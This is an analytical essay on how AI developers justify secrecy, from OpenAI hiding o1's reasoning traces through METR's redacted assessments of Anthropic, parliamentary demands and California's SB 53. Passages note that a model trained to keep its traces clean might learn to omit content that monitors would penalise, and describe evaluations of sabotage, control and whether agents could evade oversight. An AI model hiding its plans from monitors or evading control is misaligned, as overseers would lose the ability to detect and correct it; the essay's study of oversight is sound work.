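In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and showed users a model-generated summary instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the decision to "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring."

Monitoring means reading the traces for warning signs, such as plans to manipulate the user. It works only if the model writes its plans down. If a developer trains the model to keep its traces polite and within the rules, the model might learn to omit content that would be penalized. The developer therefore has to avoid training the traces this way, and some of them will then contain material that no company wants to show its customers.

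The need to monitor models is a reasonable argument for hiding raw traces from the public, but not from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's announcement offered auditors no such arrangement. Apart from a few examples it chose to publish, OpenAI hid its traces for ordinary mathematics problems as well as dangerous topics. Fear of misuse can't explain that, but either monitoring or competition can.

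In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison, who builds software on language models, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. He said losing access to that reasoning felt like "a big step backwards." A developer who runs a complicated prompt and gets a strange answer can no longer see where it went wrong.

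Outsiders lost a way to check the model. Someone who saw only a summary of GPT-5.2's trace might well have missed the sign of contamination that OpenAI later found in the raw version.

The competitive reason weakened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its traces in full. Rivals who wanted reasoning to train on then had another source. The monitoring reason did not depend on what other companies did. OpenAI therefore had a real safety reason for some secrecy about o1 and a commercial reason to make it broader.

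### Secrecy without a safety reason (2025)

In two disputes in 2025, nobody gave the risk of misuse as a reason for the secrecy. In April the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists said the stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's edge in AI.

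ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers sometimes delayed papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely. The restrictions covered sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons unfavorable to Gemini. Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

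Security can be a good reason to delay a paper about a weakness in a rival's product, as the team that extracted training data from ChatGPT did in 2023. It does not justify hiding an unflattering comparison of Gemini with another model.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would less readily release projects such as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. People who already use Gemini have more to lose when bad results are suppressed, because they could learn from those results where the product fails.

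According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google had not yet published a safety report for the newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. A company that decided what to keep secret based on how dangerous it was would have made that report a priority.

DeepMind's rules suggest how much secrecy can result from competition alone. When another developer hides similar methods and cites safety, that reason may be sincere, but competition could explain the secrecy without it. The accounts of DeepMind's rules come from unnamed scientists, some of whom had left the company, so they are better evidence that the rules had tightened than of how often managers blocked a paper.

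The other dispute concerned research on jobs. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of the economists, Tom Cunningham, had resigned in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm." Four of *WIRED*'s sources said that at least two members of the team had quit over the problem, Landymore reports in Futurism.

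A forecast of job losses would be an embarrassment hazard, in Bostrom's terms, and might encourage legislators to regulate OpenAI. It would not help anyone build a weapon or help a competitor train a model. Workers deciding whether to retrain would have good reason to want it. OpenAI is also unusually well placed to do this research, because it can see how people use its products and outsiders mostly cannot.

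OpenAI still discusses the subject in public and brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. In April 2026 its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, joined a discussion on OpenAI's forum in which the speakers argued that widespread use of AI does not automatically lead to immediate job losses. They may well be right, but if the company is more reluctant to publish gloomy results than cheerful ones, readers cannot tell how far to trust the cheerful ones.

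Earlier, Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who helped write OpenAI's updates on GPT-2, also faced problems over research he wanted to publish. Until 2024, departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing the shares they had earned. Revanur (2024) describes these terms in *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was removing them.

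A lifelong ban on criticism covers remarks about poor working conditions as well as remarks about a dangerous model. Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth group Encode Justice, worries about both discrimination today and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. People who take catastrophic misuse seriously can also object to company secrecy.

### Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could start fixing their software before attackers had a comparable model. Willison, who had disliked the secrecy around o1, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos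 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Others suspected exaggeration. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a month later that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider reaction was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. If Mythos was no more capable than other models, restricting it would look more like marketing.

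In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considering the two skills separately. The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people who considered the models equal had used results from an early version of Mythos, and others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

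The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

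Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were more than hype, and that with wide access, companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. This supports Anthropic's decision, even if the ability to find flaws was a smaller advance than the announcement suggested.

Anthropic also let outsiders test the model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found it a step up from earlier models, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, notes that the partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three develop their own AI models, though Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, and using a model does not reveal how it was trained. Even so, a company mainly concerned with keeping the model from competitors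 would have chosen different partners.

The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. A senior executive told Fortune (2026) that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place." The danger had not passed, so the case for release depended on the guardrails. Competition may also have influenced the timing, since commercial motives can lead a company to end a restriction too early as well as to keep one too long.

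The secrecy would not have worked forever, either. Later in June, Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seemed to think nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer.

Investigators of present harms lost little while Mythos Preview was restricted, because few people were using it and it was not screening job applicants or answering the public. They needed more information once Fable 5 was on sale. That model had a guardrail that worked silently and was described deep in a 319-page system card. After a backlash over it from researchers and users, Anthropic promised to be more transparent. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on internal tests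 that outsiders cannot run, though Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and how its models compare.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to Anthropic's priorities more generally. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle, she said the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots, according to the institute. She also said it had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety." Her criticism about present harms could be fair even if Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview.

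### What the tests reveal

The table applies the four tests to all six cases. The answers are judgements based on public evidence, and internal documents might change some of them.

| What the company withheld | Follows the hazard item by item? | Would survive without competitors? | Shown to non-rivals? | Ends when the danger passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Mostly | Probably | Yes | Yes, after nine months |
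| Details of GPT-4 | No | Mostly not | Promised | No date set |
| o1's reasoning | No | Partly | No offer in the announcement | No date set |
| DeepMind's papers | No | Mostly not | No evidence | Some delays end after six months |
| OpenAI's economic findings | No hazard | Probably | No evidence | No danger to pass |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly | Probably | Yes | Ended after nine weeks, with new guardrails |

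OpenAI's economic research shows why no single test is enough to identify secrecy kept for safety. Even a company with no competitors might hide bad news about jobs, so secrecy that would continue without competitors is not necessarily a safety measure.

Safety is most convincing as the reason for withholding GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, because in both cases the company held back a whole model. With GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI sold access to the model and withheld information about it. A company loses sales when it keeps a finished product off the market, which is some evidence that it believes its own warning. Hiding the details of a product already on sale costs it much less and may even protect its profits.

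Outside scrutiny matters most for widely used models, because a model can do far more harm through bias when it has millions of users than when it has hardly any. But in these six cases, safety was most convincing as a reason for secrecy where outsiders had least need to investigate. Six cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they give regulators a good reason to be more sceptical when a company cites safety to withhold information about a product it is already selling.

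### The argument about speeding up rivals

A developer can reply that its competitive and safety reasons for secrecy overlap. If it publishes a better way to train models, its rivals will build powerful models sooner. More organisations will then have dangerous systems, and each will face more pressure to hurry, leaving less time to develop safeguards. Keeping the method from competitors could therefore protect the public even if no terrorist could use it.

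OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2019. It expected that withholding GPT-2 would limit which organisations copied the model first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. It also thought nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole."

This argument complicates the test about competitors. A company that keeps a secret to avoid speeding up rivals would not keep it if it had no rivals, even if its only motive were safety. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has to show something more.

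Keeping information secret slows rivals only if having it would save them a significant amount of time. It may often not, because the developer has already revealed the most useful fact, that the product can be built, by launching it. Howard observed in 2019 that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved. The Interconnects review similarly predicted that GPT-4 would be much easier to reproduce now that people knew it existed.

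The company also has to use its lead for caution. Suppose a leading developer is 12 months away from a dangerous model and its closest rival is 18 months away. If the leader publishes its method, the rival needs only 14 months. Secrecy therefore increases the lead from two months to six, and the leader could spend the extra four months on testing without being overtaken. If it launches after 12 months instead, the first dangerous model arrives as soon as it would have with publication. The public still gets four more months with one such developer instead of two, but that is a much smaller benefit.

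A developer that withholds research for safety reasons should still publish its safety findings, since everyone benefits when its rivals are safer. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety research more important.

Safety research can be hard to separate from product research because some safety methods also make a better product. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. Publishing those methods might make rivals' models safer and also help the rivals catch up.

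Outsiders will find it difficult to check whether a company is withholding research for safety or for profit, because a company that fears an arms race would hide how it built a model from the same people as one that fears losing customers. It is also hard to judge how much time publication would save rivals, since that depends on what they already know, which they keep secret too. Every developer can also claim to be more careful than the others. OpenAI and Google can each say that their secrets would be dangerous in the other's hands, and at least one of them may be wrong.

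The best evidence that a company's safety concerns are sincere is that it acts against its own interests. It could delay its own product, or give the method it is withholding to an independent body that does not build models and let that body judge the safety argument. Whittlestone has proposed something similar to the second option, with third parties deciding what is safe to release.

In a 2023 essay, Howard warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023). Secrecy meant to slow rivals carries a similar risk. If it works, fewer companies understand the most powerful models, and outsiders depend even more on what those companies choose to disclose.

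The argument also applies only to information that would help a rival build a stronger model, such as a training recipe or an unusually efficient architecture, so it doesn't justify hiding wages or complaint counts.

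## Redacted safety reports and the terms set for outside evaluators

In November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from an outside assessment of its own research, arguing that publishing it could speed up rivals. The assessors had already seen that evidence, but everyone else has to trust their reading of it.

Outside assessments often start from a risk report, in which a developer presents arguments and evidence about how dangerous its models are. The developer redacts passages before publishing the report, but may show the full version to an outside evaluator, who then publishes a verdict. How useful that verdict is to readers depends largely on what the evaluator is allowed to tell them about the redacted passages.

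### Shallow and deep secrets

David Pozen, the legal scholar who warned that officials could abuse the mosaic theory, later distinguished between shallow and deep government secrets, which helps in comparing these arrangements. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), he calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that officials are keeping something from them, and deep when they do not. Depth is a matter of degree, and a secret gets shallower as more people, and more kinds of people, learn of it, and as they learn more and learn it sooner.

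A visible redaction is a shallow secret, because readers know that something has been withheld. They can guess at it from the rest of the page, put less weight on the conclusion, or ask a court for the original. If the company rewrites the page to leave no gap, the secret is deep, and nobody outside knows there is anything to ask for. Deep secrecy is occasionally right, since just knowing that an encryption system has a weakness can help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from challenging the decision to keep the secret, so it needs a much better reason than a visible redaction does.

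### Four questions about a redaction

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to review a pilot report on sabotage, which here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a version with the planned redactions, and an internal team's critique. METR sent a checklist of facts it needed Anthropic to confirm, then followed up in writing and in interviews, asking among other things whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. Both sides revised their documents several times. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor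 and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kinds of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** does the evaluator agree with the reasons the company gives in public?
3. **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
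4. **Materiality:** do any of them matter to the evaluator's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions relatively small in scope. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

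Anthropic said it redacted passages to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that at least one of these reasons applied to every redaction, and judged the balance reasonable. It thought publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

Only one group of redactions was material. It covered the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) from an earlier model to Opus 4, and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report acknowledged that Anthropic had shared this information with METR. Readers did not get the estimate, but they learned that it existed and that the conclusion relied on it.

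This was a good process for a modest set of cuts. It was also more lenient toward Anthropic than the rule for withholding would be, because the balance criterion includes commercial interests, which the rule excludes. METR assessed the two reasons together, so readers of the review can't tell how many passages would have stayed in if Anthropic had no competitors. METR also published its checklist without Anthropic's answers, which it was not free to release.

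### Evidence kept outside the report

A company can also leave evidence out of its report altogether, without a black bar to show that something is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on whether its models could automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material that Anthropic supplied separately and did not publish, including an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey.

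An evaluator who applied the four criteria only to blacked-out passages would miss all of this. METR's list turned what could have been a deep secret into a shallow one. If the evaluator had been unable to mention the supplement, readers would have thought they had seen the whole case.

METR was also free to criticize the case, and in May METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, because the survey sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

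Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one anticipating the changes, and described the differences. It had done much the same in March, when METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 from an unredacted copy. Publishing both reviews prevents a company from fixing its mistakes during the review without the public learning what they were.

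That spring METR also tried assessing several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It states that, except where noted, none of the four redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can therefore take the absence of a note as METR's statement that nothing important was redacted.

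That assurance covers only the companies in the finished report. If a company can see its likely result and withdraw without public notice, its withdrawal is a deep secret, because a study that began with five companies would look exactly like one that began with four. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to withdraw. Naming the participants at the start would prevent this without revealing anything about how they train their models.

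### The dispute over publication rights

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence."

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two main sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to a rival. One said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working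 at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who spends months inside a company will learn things that a competitor would pay for. A ban on serving two companies at once addresses it fairly directly, though it also makes companies harder to compare. Observation by management seems more harmful, because an employee who has doubts about a safety test may not mention them to an evaluator while a manager is listening.

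Another source told Reuters that what a laboratory considers its most important intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Training methods are an obvious example. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

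Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share all safety-relevant information, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

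*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) begins with the terms for METR's first assessment under this arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

These terms are compatible with a narrow reading of Amodei's promise. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the reasoning the public could see. METR's right to say that a finding rested on missing evidence keeps the secret shallow, meaning that readers can know something was withheld. Without that right, they could mistake a redacted assessment for a complete one.

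Guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED) recognises fewer reasons for withholding information. *What information should AI evaluators share?* tells evaluators to withhold sensitive details where sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil a test. It does not list harm to a company's competitive position, although a company could argue that speeding up its rivals compromises safety.

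### What Anthropic removed in November

METR published the assessment on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

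METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative for reaching them.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In 2025 it had also cited misuse as a reason. The argument about speeding up rivals is strongest here, because a competitor could use an account of how AI speeds up AI research to speed up its own, but commercial motives could also explain the redactions.

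METR tried to show readers what was withheld by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article on the prospect of AI that builds better AI, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One of METR's central conclusions was that it had found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Readers know that an analysis of this exists but cannot judge whether it is convincing.

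METR itself described much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so a second expert could reasonably reach a different conclusion. One trustworthy reader might be enough if the evidence were a single number that anyone would read the same way.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The science of whether people could lose control of AI is very young, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Cotra works at METR, but she too had to use the public version of the November assessment when she analysed it, because she had not been on the project.

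Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and METR called its access to internal research data unprecedented. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. That is a sensible view of one voluntary assessment, but it would be less comfortable as the basis for a permanent arrangement, because the company would decide each time what redactions to require.

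### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work also showed how the public version of a report can change the meaning of a finding. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

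METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The number matters because Anthropic's own published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, use it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. A reader of the public sentence would conclude that Anthropic was below this threshold.

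A rough calculation shows how much doubt the sentence left out. Suppose the true speed-up varies around a central estimate *c*, with an uncertainty *σ* measured on a logarithmic scale. Then

**P(true speed-up > 2) = 1 − Φ(ln(2 / c) / σ)**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance of a result below a given point on a bell curve. Let *σ* be 0.2, or about 20% in either direction, which is an invented figure. If *c* is 1.97, the chance that the true value exceeds two is about 47%. If the estimate was too high, as Anthropic suspected, and *c* should be 1.8, the chance is still about 30%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests something much closer to zero.

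The public sentence was literally true of the central estimate. The change may not have been deliberate, since someone cutting figures can easily cut the doubt along with them. But the argument about helping rivals gives little support for leaving the doubt out. The words "it seems plausible" wouldn't help a competitor build anything, and the public report had already revealed that AI was speeding up the research.

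METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, and also finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the non-public details behind that judgement, but the comparison between the two versions still reached the public, which reflects well on both the company and the arrangement.

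Until then, outsiders could not have discovered the difference. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the August report for volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information, on the presumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it." There is no evidence that Anthropic omitted anything worse than this, but readers had to presume it had not, and only someone with the private version could check.

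The table sorts what Anthropic withheld in these cases by Pozen's distinction.

| What Anthropic withheld | What outsiders could tell | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the 2025 sabotage report | Where each cut was, its general subject and the reasons | Shallow |
| Answers to METR's 2025 checklist | The questions | Shallow |
| The supplement to the February 2026 report | What sort of evidence it contained, from METR's list | Shallow, thanks to METR |
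| Its doubt about the factor of 2 | Nothing, until METR's review | Deep from August to November 2026 |
| Most of the key evidence in the November assessment | That it existed and mattered, with descriptions of some of it | Shallow |

### The request from the British Parliament

Because METR had said what was missing, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, could ask for it. On 27 November he wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head in Britain and Ireland. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne asked for the complete assessment by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction.

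British politicians already had reasons to worry about access. In September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Nine days before Byrne's letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of statutory powers to access models.

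White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline that Anthropic would give the committee neither the full assessment nor the omitted information. The letter describes the omitted information as "highly commercially sensitive" and says it could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

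This was a candid admission, and White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Reuters describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market flotations. An investor may see a sudden doubling in the speed of AI research as good news, even though it is a warning to a safety researcher. Anthropic's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it might be, because a company could endorse that finding without acting against its interests.

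White's letter gives one general reason for all the redactions, so the committee can't tell from it which ones cover training methods that a rival could copy and which cover analysis that would merely help readers judge METR's conclusions.

Byrne wrote again the same day, accepting that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but arguing that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee" (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. By 5 December there was no public reply.

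The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. Members of Parliament do not train AI models, so the information would reach rivals only if someone leaked it. A leak is possible, since the committee has 11 members as well as staff. A company that shows a document to one legislature can also expect others to ask. Anthropic made neither point in its letter. If it does, the committee could reduce the risk of a leak by limiting who reads the document and where.

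In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else the company knows on the subject. The law determines what a legislature or regulator can force a company to hand over, but most of what outsiders have learned in these cases so far came from a company's voluntary agreement with its evaluator.

### Getting invited back

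Outside evaluators depend on the companies they judge. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written minimum conditions for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large loopholes. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The conditions also cannot stop evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

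METR's record is some evidence against this worry. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and by autumn it had deeper access than before. But one case can't settle the matter, and Anthropic had by then promised stronger outside assessment, so dropping a critic would have been embarrassing. Readers also can't see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to shut evaluators out altogether. But if the company could still choose which evaluator to hire, evaluators would still have a reason to please it.

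### Who looks for present harms

Embedded evaluators have more access to a developer's records than almost any other outsider, so they could in principle answer many of the questions about bias, privacy and labour that black-box tests and leaked documents leave unanswered. But the published scopes of their work suggest that they are investigating other subjects.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects: alignment, control, and how much AI speeds up research. To assess alignment, METR would study a developer's internal incidents and whether training hides worse behaviour. To assess control, it would study whether a company's AI agents could get away with serious harm. The 2025 sabotage report had an even narrower scope. According to METR's review, the report did not aim to cover politically biased content, or even novices using a model to make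 biological weapons.

Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER. Anthropic works with the consultancy Accenture too, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose researcher Sasha Luccioni criticised the secrecy about the human work behind GPT-4. The range of subjects evaluated could therefore widen. But none of the scopes METR has published includes discrimination against job applicants, personal details in training data or the pay of data workers, and these subjects are also outside SecureBio's speciality.

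The gap comes from companies' choices about whom to invite besides METR and SecureBio, which are not at fault for specialising. A team that can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities may know very little about employment law and would probably do a poor job of a labour audit.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that the practical obstacles to outside access are manageable. The company let outsiders read internal data, examine staffing records and interview employees, even though it considered leaks on the subject especially damaging. Much of what labour and privacy investigators need, such as labelling contracts and complaint records, is less useful to a rival than what METR saw.

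The publication terms would need to change, though. A company with the right to redact any non-public information could remove a contractor's name or an hourly wage from the published findings as easily as a training method, without having to claim that the information could help an attacker or speed up a competitor. The evaluator could report that a redaction had affected its findings. A journalist would then know that there was something to look for, but workers would still have to leak their payslips for the wages to become public.

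## What the law lets a company withhold

METR's agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. AI transparency laws are stricter because they list the grounds for withholding information. Most of these laws allow commercial secrecy as a ground alongside safety, but the rule for withholding does not allow commercial secrecy.

The table compares two American state laws and three European rules on what a company may withhold, on what ground, who checks the claim, and whether the public learns that something is missing. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

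| Rule | What can stay secret | Permitted grounds | Who checks | Does the public learn that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Passages in required safety documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody beforehand; the Attorney General can sue later | Yes, usually with a reason |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same | Yes, usually with a reason |
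| EU code of practice | Parts of the public summaries of safety reports | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office, which gets the full report | Not necessarily |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | What regulators obtain from companies | Trade secrets, security, investigations, legal proceedings, classified information | The regulators, who hold the material | Not necessarily |
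| EU AI Act, Article 49(4) | Register entries for police, migration and border systems | The area of use is enough | The Commission and certain national authorities | Only that a hidden section exists |

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments.

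A developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The word "necessary" helps outsiders because a company that blacks out a whole page to hide one line is withholding more than the statute allows. The description keeps the secret shallow, in Pozen's sense, and the five-year rule means the original should still exist if a court asks for it.

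But a developer has to explain only what it redacts, and SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of its summary has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The redaction rule probably didn't cover METR's November assessment, since METR published it and SB 53 did not require it.

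SB 53 also creates no procedure for a regulator to compare the redacted and full versions. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the law's threshold for a large developer. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, an earlier draft would have required outside auditors to check every year from 2030 whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law has no such requirement.

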